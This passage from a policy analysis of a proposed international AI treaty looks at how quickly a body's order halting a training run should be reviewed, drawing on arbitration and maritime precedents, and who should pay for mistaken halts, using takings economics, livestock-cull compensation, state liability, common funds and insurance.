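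A quick ruling can differ greatly from the final one. In February 2022 a laboratory reported a banned heart drug in a sample from Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her and lifted the suspension a day later. The Olympic arbitrators let her skate, partly because missing the event would have harmed her irreparably. In January 2024 another panel banned her for four years, counted from December 2021, and cancelled her results. Officials could reassign the medals two years late, but nobody could undo the release of a dangerous model in the same way.

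Commercial arbitration has emergency arbitrators, who rule alone before the full panel is appointed. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives them five days after they receive the case, and the International Chamber of Commerce gives them 15. They can sometimes rule against governments. In January 2015 a Stockholm emergency arbitrator ordered Ukraine not to charge the British gas producer JKX royalties above 28 percent. More than a year later, JKX was still trying to get Ukrainian courts to enforce the order. An AI treaty would need to oblige the host state to carry out an interim ruling as promptly as it carried out the halt.

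A prompt release case takes about a month. The tribunal's rules call for a hearing within 15 days of the application and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends. The judges can meet these deadlines because they leave the main dispute to another forum.

AI is advancing quickly enough for these differences to matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). The table applies that rate to the time each procedure takes.

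| Procedure | Time to a decision | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic arbitration | 24 hours | Under 1% |
| Emergency arbitrator, Stockholm | 5 days | 3% |
| Emergency arbitrator, International Chamber of Commerce | 15 days | 10% |
| Wind farm injunctions, from filing | 11 to 27 days | 7% to 19% |
| Prompt release of ships | About 30 days | 21% |
| India's aviation appeal | About a year | About ninefold |
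| A three-year arbitration | 3 years | About a thousandfold |

Three years would be quick for an investment treaty case, but it would span ten doublings. A developer that won its case then would have a checkpoint far behind anything its rivals were selling.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, put progress at about tenfold a year, which matches METR's later figure, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even at the pace of about threefold a year that it gives for the period before 2024, three years would bring a 27-fold increase, which would still be enough to make the halted model obsolete. METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a model loses commercial value.

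Rapid AI progress reduces the benefit of a halt over time, as well as the value of older models. If the body stopped a run because of what the model could do, and five models on the market can do the same a year later, keeping the run stopped protects very little. This is one reason to give every halt an expiry date.

### A sample timetable

The timetable below is only an illustration. It allows five days for the first review, as in Stockholm, and a month for the full decision, as in prompt release cases. The halt stays in force throughout unless a reviewer lifts it.

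| Time after the order | What happens | What evidence reviewers could test |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Training stops. The developer saves and seals a checkpoint, and may use the chips for other work. | None yet |
| 24 hours | The body sends the developer written reasons and the test logs, leaving out dangerous details. | Whether the right people approved the order, and whether the logs support the test report |
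| Day 5 | A judge and two evaluators carry out a first review. | Obvious errors in the test, and whether a narrower order would be enough |
| Days 6 to 20 | Evaluators who did not run the first test repeat it with new questions. | The checkpoint itself, compared with models already on the market |
| Day 25 | The panel holds a full hearing. | The new results, and questioning of both sides' experts and an outside scientist |
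| Day 30 | The panel lifts the halt, lifts it on conditions or confirms it. | Nothing new |
| Day 45 | The halt lapses unless the council votes to renew it, with new written reasons. | Anything learned since the hearing |

Twenty-four hours is enough time to provide written reasons because the council should already have had them when it voted. If the body missed this deadline, the developer could ask the judge to end the halt without waiting for day 5. If the developer handed over its own records late, the remaining deadlines would be postponed by the same number of days.

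At the first review, the panel would ask only whether the body had evidence about this run that, if correct, pointed to a serious danger. BOEM's orders would probably have failed that test. By day 30 the panel would know much more, and could reasonably expect the body to show that the danger was real.

In the nerve-agent example, the developer would receive the logs after a day and find that the model had seen the test answers. On day 5 the panel would probably keep the halt in place, because a spoiled test does not show that a model is safe, but it would order a new test immediately. If the model failed to plan a nerve agent when given the new questions, training could resume by day 30. For a developer with 100,000 idle rented chips, as in the earlier example, the rent would be about $144 million instead of $576 million.

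If the director had signed the order alone, the developer would also learn this within a day. The panel could then give the council until day 5 to vote, and lift the halt if the council had not voted by then.

The timetable would help a developer much less if its model gave convincing answers that chemists needed four months to disprove. The panel would have to rule on day 30, before the chemists had finished, and it would probably confirm the halt. The renewal vote on day 45 would at least make the council look at the chemists' progress. But a nervous council might renew the halt every time, so each renewal should require evidence gathered since the last one.

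Letting a halt lapse carries the opposite risk, because a dangerous run could restart if the council deadlocked. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring any training that resumed after a lapse to be monitored and to proceed in short stages, with a test after each, until the panel or the council decided otherwise.

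## Who should pay for a halt that proves mistaken?

Even if reviewers lifted a mistaken halt after 30 days, the chips would have stood idle for a month. The developer could bear that loss, or the treaty could pass it to the host state, the state that demanded the halt, a common fund or an insurer. An international body that pays nothing for halts has little reason to avoid unnecessary ones, while a developer that bears the whole loss has a reason to hide a test result that would trigger a halt. Some payment rules correct the first problem but not the second.

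### The cost of 30 days

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, thirty days cost about $700 million. The largest site in November 2026 was slightly bigger, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The estimate depends on how long the chips stay useful. If they last seven years, the annual cost falls to about $7 billion, and if they last only three, it rises to about $13 billion, so a month costs between $575 million and $1.07 billion. Switching the chips off would save little, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts all operating expenses, including electricity, at $0.9 billion a year, or about $74 million for the 30 days.

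A developer would lose the full $700 million only if the whole site stood idle, and large sites often do several jobs at once. In May, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there to Anthropic, according to a company filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Most developers also have plenty of other work for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and that experiments, data generation and other research used the rest.

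A developer could also rent out its chips during a halt. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for capacity earlier in 2026. A developer that left its cluster idle in such a market would have trouble claiming the whole cost.

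Ending the lease on a computing cluster may take longer than the halt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. A tenant that gave notice under such a contract on the first day of a halt would still owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period.

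### Why full compensation can waste money

The economic theory of compensation for government action began with land. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) examines when a government should pay for private land it takes, and finds that full compensation leads owners to invest too much in land the government may need.

Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out the argument in a simple model that also covers regulations. An owner spends x dollars on a property, which makes it worth V(x). There is then a chance p that the government takes it, gains a public benefit B and pays the owner C(x). The expected values are:

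Society: pB + (1 − p)V(x) − x

Owner: pC(x) + (1 − p)V(x) − x

Society is best off if the owner stops spending when another dollar adds only a dollar of expected value. This happens when (1 − p)V′(x) = 1, where p is the chance that the government takes the property and V′(x) is the value that the extra dollar adds if the owner keeps it. But if the government pays full value for property it takes, the owner keeps spending until V′(x) = 1, as if the government could never take the property.

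Suppose a developer could spend another $100 million on a run and earn $110 million if the run finishes, but the international body has a 20 percent chance of banning the run for good. The spending would return $88 million on average, so the developer should not spend the money. With full compensation, it receives $110 million either way and goes ahead, which wastes $12 million on average. A 30-day halt would waste less because the developer keeps its checkpoint.

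Paying no compensation or a fixed amount avoids this waste, because the payment doesn't grow when the developer spends more. A treaty could pay a standard daily rate instead of actual costs. Epoch AI's estimate works out to about $23,000 per megawatt per day, and a developer that had overpaid for its chips would bear the difference. The rate would solve only part of the problem, because it would still reward building a larger cluster.

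Zero compensation works less well when the developer can influence the decision to halt. Blume and colleagues found that neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient when owners can influence whether their property is taken. An owner who expects too little compensation may spend more on the property to make it too valuable to take. A developer could likewise spend heavily early in a run so that stopping it looks wasteful.

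A developer that feared a halt without compensation might also rush to finish its training run before the evaluators came back. Miceli and Segerson cite evidence that American forest owners similarly were more likely to cut their timber early if they were near colonies of an endangered woodpecker, whose arrival could have led to a ban on logging.

### Paying only for unjustified halts

Zero compensation has a second weakness, which is that officials may ignore costs that do not appear in their budget. Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, proposed a rule meant to restrain the regulator without encouraging owners to overspend. The government pays in full if its regulation was inefficient, meaning that it cost more than it was worth, and otherwise pays nothing:

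C = V(x) if B < V(x*)

C = 0 if B ≥ V(x*)

Here V is the value the owner loses, B is the benefit of the regulation, and x* is the amount a sensible owner would have spent. Using x* stops an owner from making a regulation look inefficient by spending too much beforehand.

In the model the government knows B when it decides. An AI body would have only an estimate, so a version for halts needs two more quantities. Let L be the cost of the halt to a developer that had spent sensibly, q the chance that the model is dangerous, and D the harm that the halt would prevent if it is:

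Payment = L if q × D < L

Payment = 0 if q × D ≥ L

If a halt costs $700 million and prevents an expected $350 million of harm, the body would have to pay twice what the halt is worth, so it does not issue the order. If the halt prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, the body pays nothing and goes ahead. The developer knows it will receive nothing for a justified halt, so it has no reason to overspend. In theory the body never pays, which also avoids the economic cost of raising the money through taxes.

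### One halt under four payment rules

To compare how each rule would affect the body and the developer, suppose that 10 percent of training runs are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, the test would flag 90 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags would be correct.

Suppose also that a 30-day halt costs $700 million and gives the developer enough time to repair a dangerous model that would otherwise cause $7 billion of damage. The halt is then worth its cost whenever the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

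The developer runs the test first and can hide the result. If it does, it has a 30 percent chance of being caught, in which case it pays a $1 billion fine and loses $700 million from the halt without compensation. Hiding the result therefore costs it an average of 0.3 × $1.7 billion, or $510 million, and it reports the result only if reporting costs less.

| Payment rule | Chance of danger at which the body halts | Average payment per alarm | Developer's average loss from reporting | Does it report? |
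|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the developer | Anything above zero | Nothing | $700 million | No |
| The body pays for every halt | 10% | $700 million | Nothing | Yes |
| The body pays if the model proves harmless | 9% | $233 million | $467 million | Yes, narrowly |
| The body pays only if the halt was unjustified | 10% | Nothing | $700 million | No |

The table assumes that the body cares about preventing harm and about its own budget, but not about the developer's losses. Real officials would also worry about criticism, so even a body that paid no compensation would probably not halt a run on the slightest suspicion.

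Miceli and Segerson's rule leads the body to halt at exactly the right point but gives the developer no reason to report. An alarm that is right two times out of three easily justifies the halt, so the developer would lose the whole $700 million. Miceli and Segerson note in their 2011 chapter that uncompensated owners have no incentive to help regulators collect information about their land.

Compensating developers when the halted model is harmless is a good compromise only if the developer knows no more than the test reveals. A developer that privately believes the alarm is false expects full repayment and reports the alarm. One that has seen further evidence of danger expects no repayment, so it would lose $700 million by reporting the alarm and only $510 million on average by hiding it. As a result, the body would mostly receive reports about harmless models.

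The same rule would discourage the body from finding out whether it had been wrong. If it owes $700 million once somebody proves the model harmless, it will be slow to let anyone test the checkpoint.

A larger fine could replace compensation. If a developer that hides test results has a 30 percent chance of being caught, a fine above about $1.63 billion would make it report them even without compensation for a halt. This is cheaper for the body than paying for halts, but it works only if somebody has a realistic chance of discovering hidden results. At a 5 percent chance, the fine would have to exceed $13 billion.

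### When nobody can measure the danger

The example assumes that a dangerous model would cause $7 billion of damage. Suppose instead that the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of it is 1 in 1,000, a halt prevents an expected $1 billion of harm and is worth its $700 million cost. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the halt prevents an expected $500 million of harm, and under Miceli and Segerson's rule the body has to pay.

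No existing test could distinguish those two chances, and hindsight would barely help. If the body halted 20 such runs and every model turned out to be harmless, that result would have been 98 percent likely under the first chance and 99 percent likely under the second. Judges could study the whole record and still not know whether any of the halts had been justified.

Whoever judges the claim would have to rely on a presumption. If they accepted the body's own estimate of the danger, it would never pay, and the liability rule would not affect its decisions. It would pay for almost every halt, including justified ones, if they required it to prove the danger. If each halted run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, preventing one disaster would take about 1,000 halts and cost $700 billion. The world as a whole would benefit, but no international organisation could afford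 to pay that much.

The rule also fails if payment does not hurt the people who decide. If its members' taxpayers fund every award, a council may treat $700 million as somebody else's concern, much as the American nuclear regulator treated the cost of replacement electricity.

A tribunal can still ask whether the body did its work properly. In the nerve-agent example, it could find, without estimating the chance of a disaster, that the council should have read the evaluators' logs. This negligence test is less ambitious than asking whether the halt was efficient. It would identify careless orders but not careful ones that cost too much. For extreme dangers, it is probably the best test available.

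### Paying farmers to report disease

Governments have dealt with a similar reporting problem on farms. A farmer who reports a sick animal may lose the whole herd to a compulsory cull. Many countries therefore pay farmers for culled animals.

The details of the payment matter. When British officials cull poultry because of bird flu, they pay for healthy birds but not for those already sick or dead, so a farmer who delays reporting an outbreak has fewer birds left to be paid for. Since October 2022, England has calculated the payment from the planned start of the cull, so that farmers do not lose money while they wait for officials to arrive.

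An AI treaty could copy this by paying part of the idle costs of any developer that reported its own bad result within, say, 48 hours, and paying less for each further day of delay. Developers would receive the payment whether or not the model proved dangerous, so those with the worst results would have as much reason to report as the others. In the example, paying half the idle costs would reduce the loss from reporting to $350 million, well below the $510 million expected cost of hiding the result.

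A developer might then be less careful to avoid building a dangerous model, since it could recover half its losses if it were caught. Farm compensation schemes face the same problem and often attach conditions. England, for example, reduces its payments for cattle with tuberculosis if the farmer tested the herd late. A halt treaty could compensate only developers that had followed an approved testing plan.

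The comparison is also limited because a farmer whose cattle have foot-and-mouth disease usually did not create the disease, whereas a developer makes its own model. Compensating developers for the full cost of stopping a dangerous model would come close to paying them to build one.

Denmark's mink cull shows how expensive a cull can become when a government orders it before it has the legal power to do so. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because it feared a mutated coronavirus on the farms would weaken vaccines. It had no legal power to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected areas. Two weeks later the health ministry said the variant had probably died out. In January 2021 the government and other parties agreed on compensation that they expected to cost up to 18.8 billion kroner, or about $3 billion.

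The order was therefore at least partly unlawful, and perhaps also unnecessary in hindsight. The farmers got compensation through a political agreement, without having to prove either point in court. AI developers could not count on the same sympathy. Many of Denmark's thousand or so mink farms were family businesses, while a halted developer might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Ships stopped on suspicion

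Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or a few other offences. If the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them, Article 110(3) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entitles it to compensation for any loss or damage (treaty text from IHRDA's collection of legal materials).

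The ship's owner does not have to show that the warship's captain acted badly to be compensated. Applied to AI, this rule would compensate a developer for an order that was justified when made but unnecessary in hindsight. It would suit boardings better than halts, because a boarding party can search a hold in a few hours and establish whether there are slaves on board, while evaluators may never establish that a model is safe. The clause also doesn't name a payer or a court, and a halt treaty would need to name both.

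MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a narrower rule. Article 7 entitles a ship to compensation if port officials *unduly* detain or delay it (treaty text from the IEA Database Project). Under a similar rule, a developer could be compensated for the days after the body should have lifted the halt, even if the original order was sound. In the nerve-agent case, the undue delay might begin on the day somebody should have read the logs.

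### Charging the state that demanded the halt

Scher and colleagues' draft would let one state's inspector block a run in another state. Requiring a state to pay for any mistaken halt it demands would give it a reason to check its evidence first.

A 1998 ship seizure is a precedent for making the state that requested a mistaken halt pay for it. Italy suspected that a Panamanian tanker, the *Norstar*, was selling fuel to yachts in breach of Italian customs law, and asked Spain to seize it. Italian courts later acquitted everyone involved. Panama sued Italy at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, where Italy argued that Spain was the proper defendant because it had made the seizure. The judges disagreed and ordered Italy to pay compensation in 2019.

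But a charge for every mistake would deter the wrong states. A small country might learn from a whistleblower that a foreign model was dangerous. At the error rates above, it would pay an average of $233 million for reporting the danger, and might well stay silent. A large state whose own developer would gain $1 billion from a rival's month of delay could pay the entire $700 million and still be $300 million better off.

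Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* says that a state may have to pay for an inspection it requested only if it abused its right to request one. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member state. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, and neither of the two states may vote. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the Council must examine whether that state should pay any of the inspection's costs.

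No state appears to have demanded such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how the Council would apply the clause. The clause concerns the costs of the inspection and does not clearly cover a factory's lost production.

For AI, the 12-hour vote may be more useful than the charge. If the vote blocks an abusive request before the chips stop, almost no money is lost, whereas a rich state can accept a later bill as the price of delaying a competitor. A state that abused the power could also lose its right to demand halts for a few years, and it could not pay to get that right back sooner.

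### Charging the host state

The host state is probably the worst choice to pay for the body's mistakes, even though it carries out the halt and is the easiest party to sue. Suppose Norway would suffer 2 percent of the $7 billion in damage, or $140 million. If it had to pay whenever a halted model proved harmless, it would want to be at least 83 percent sure of the danger before enforcing a halt. Only 67 percent of the test's alarms are correct, so Norway would refuse even though the halt was clearly worthwhile for the world.

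Norway might stop hosting large clusters, and developers would move to countries less willing to enforce halts. The host should pay only for its own errors, which would still encourage Norwegian officials to carry out orders carefully.

### A common fund

A fund can compensate a developer without making any one state afraid to act. Its other effects depend on who pays into it.

If member states fund the compensation, their taxpayers insure some of the world's richest companies, which brings back the overinvestment that Blume and colleagues described. Contributions from developers could cancel that effect. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) shows that compensation need not change how much owners invest if the same owners pay for it through taxes.

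In the earlier example, full compensation gave a developer a reason to spend $100 million on a run that had a 20 percent chance of a permanent ban. If the fund charges each developer 20 percent of its insured value, the extra $110 million of value raises that developer's contributions by $22 million. The developer then expects to keep $88 million, which is too little to justify spending $100 million.

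The result depends on charging each developer according to its risk. Miceli's landowners all face the same chance of losing their land, but some AI developers would be more likely to face a halt than others. A flat charge would make careful developers pay for reckless ones. The fund could charge more for runs near a danger threshold and less for developers with good testing records, though it would need several years of experience with halts to set the rates well.

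Such a fund need not be expensive. If the body wrongly halted three one-gigawatt runs a year, paying the idle costs in full would take $2.1 billion. Spread across 20 gigawatts of registered clusters, that is about 1.2 percent of what they cost to own and run.

Shipping has used a similar arrangement for decades, though it pays victims of pollution rather than owners of detained ships. One treaty listed by the international ports association (IAPH, 2020) created a fund for oil spills. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea contribute to the fund, which pays for damage beyond what the shipowner's insurance covers, up to a limit. An AI fund could have two accounts, one for halted developers and one for people harmed by a model that the body failed to stop. Developers would then have an interest in the body avoiding both kinds of error.

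### Insurers

An insurer would have good reason to examine a developer's safety tests, and could charge less if the developer planned for hold points. At the 5 percent false alarm rate above, insuring a harmless run against a $700 million loss would cost $35 million before the insurer added its expenses and profit.

Real insurers would struggle to calculate that rate, because no international body has ever halted a run. They could also face many claims at once. A software error closed five American reactors on the same day in 1979, and a faulty AI test could similarly stop ten developers and cost insurers $7 billion. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank Group, insures foreign investors against expropriation, but its cover generally excludes genuine, non-discriminatory regulation. Any host state would describe a halt as regulation of that kind.

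Miceli and Segerson report an argument that governments should compensate owners because private insurance against such losses is generally unavailable. That argument is stronger for a family with one plot of land than for an AI developer whose many investors can spread their money across companies.

Insurance might also discourage developers from reporting bad test results. An insurer that covers halts loses money when a client reports an alarming checkpoint to the body. The treaty should therefore void any policy that penalises a developer for reporting. Policies should also leave about the first week of each halt uninsured, so that developers still try to avoid one.

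### The case for paying nothing

Leaving the whole loss with the developer is simple, and there are good arguments for it. Once the treaty is in force, anyone who buys shares in a developer knows that the body may halt its runs. The share price should already reflect that risk, so compensating the buyer for a later halt would be a windfall. Miceli and Segerson point out that this reasoning does not cover people who already owned shares when states announced the treaty, since they bore the fall in price. Their loss justifies at most a single payment at the start, rather than compensation for each later halt.

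A general halt also benefits the companies it stops. If every training run above a threshold has to pause for a month, each developer loses that time but is protected from the others' dangerous models. American courts sometimes treat such shared benefits as a form of compensation. This reasoning does not apply to an order that halts only one developer.

Miceli and Segerson cite an early estimate that compensating American landowners for limits on developing wetlands would cost $350 billion to $400 billion in 1994 dollars. A government that had to pay that much would probably have protected much less land. An AI body that had to compensate developers from a small budget might let dangerous runs continue for the same reason.

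These are good arguments against full compensation for every halt. They are much weaker against compensation for unlawful or careless orders, which a competent body can avoid issuing, and they don't address the problem of developers hiding test results. If the treaty provides no compensation, the body will need large fines and frequent inspections to learn what developers know.

### How much of the loss?

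Idle costs are much easier to prove than lost profits. In 1999, the Hamburg tribunal awarded about $2.1 million plus interest for Guinea's detention of the tanker *Saiga*. The award included lost hire under the ship's charter. In the *Norstar* case, Panama claimed more than $27 million for the ship's owners, but the tribunal awarded $285,000 plus interest for the ship and nothing for lost income.

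Tribunals can in principle award lost earnings. The categories of loss in *Republic of Malta v Democratic Republic of São Tomé and Príncipe*, an arbitration over another detained tanker, included lost earnings, repairs, the value of the cargo and damage to reputation. The arbitrators found that São Tomé had acted wrongfully but left the amount of compensation for a later stage. Unlike a ship's daily hire, however, a month's delay to an unfinished model has no market rate.

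Leaving out lost profits would weaken the incentive to report. Suppose a month's delay would cost the developer $800 million in sales lost to rivals, in addition to the cost of its idle chips. Even if the body repaid all the idle costs, reporting would cost the developer $800 million. Hiding the result would cost an expected $750 million (0.3 × $2.5 billion), so the developer would hide it. The body could fix this by paying for some lost profits or by raising the fine from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Raising the fine would not require anyone to guess what the model would have earned.

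A cap would make the fund's costs predictable but could have the same side effect. If the body paid at most $300 million for a model that proved harmless, the average loss from reporting would rise from $467 million to $600 million, and the developer in the table would go back to hiding. The body would also halt at a 4 percent chance of danger, well below the efficient 10 percent. A daily cap would be better than a cap per halt because the body would keep paying for as long as it delayed.

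Compensation should fall when the developer caused part of the loss. A developer that handed over its records 12 days late, for example, might be compensated for only 18 days of a 30-day halt, or $420 million. The model bill from the Center for AI Policy would compensate only "innocent parties", but an all-or-nothing test of innocence would lead to disputes over every small breach. Subtracting the days that a breach added is easier and still leaves the body responsible for its share of the loss.

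### Which wrong orders would each rule cover?

The existing rules would treat the three kinds of wrong order quite differently.

| Rule | Unlawful order | Order mistaken when made | Order unnecessary in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unfounded suspicion at sea | Payment if the model proves harmless | Payment if the model proves harmless | Payment |
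| Undue delay under MARPOL | Probably payment | Probably payment | Payment only for days after the halt should have ended |
| Abuse under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The requesting state may pay if it abused its right | The same | Nothing |
| Miceli and Segerson | Payment only if the halt was not worth its cost | Payment if the evidence showed too little danger | Nothing |
| Payment for reporting, as on farms | Payment if the developer reported | Payment if the developer reported | Payment if the developer reported |

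Unlawful orders are the clearest case for making the body pay from its own budget, because its officials can avoid them by following the rules. The payment should cover only the delay that the breach caused. For the halt that the director signed two days before the council would have approved it, the body would owe about $47 million in idle costs for a one-gigawatt cluster. It should pay this even if the model was dangerous, because the director skipped the vote, but the danger is a good reason not to pay for the rest of the month.

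If an order was mistaken when it was made and the body was careless with the evidence, the body should pay the developer's proven idle costs. It should recover the money from any state that knowingly supplied a false report. The developer should not have to wait for the dispute with that state to end, so a common fund could pay the developer first and pursue the state afterwards.

When a halt proves unnecessary only in hindsight, nobody was at fault, so there is no misconduct for compensation to deter. The main reason to pay is to encourage other developers to report, so the money should go to developers that came forward themselves. It makes sense for all developers to fund these payments, since they all benefit if a rival reports a dangerous model in time. In the version of the nerve-agent case where chemists needed four months to show that the plans would not work, a developer would recover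 part of its costs if it had reported the result on the first day, but nothing if it had waited for inspectors to find it.
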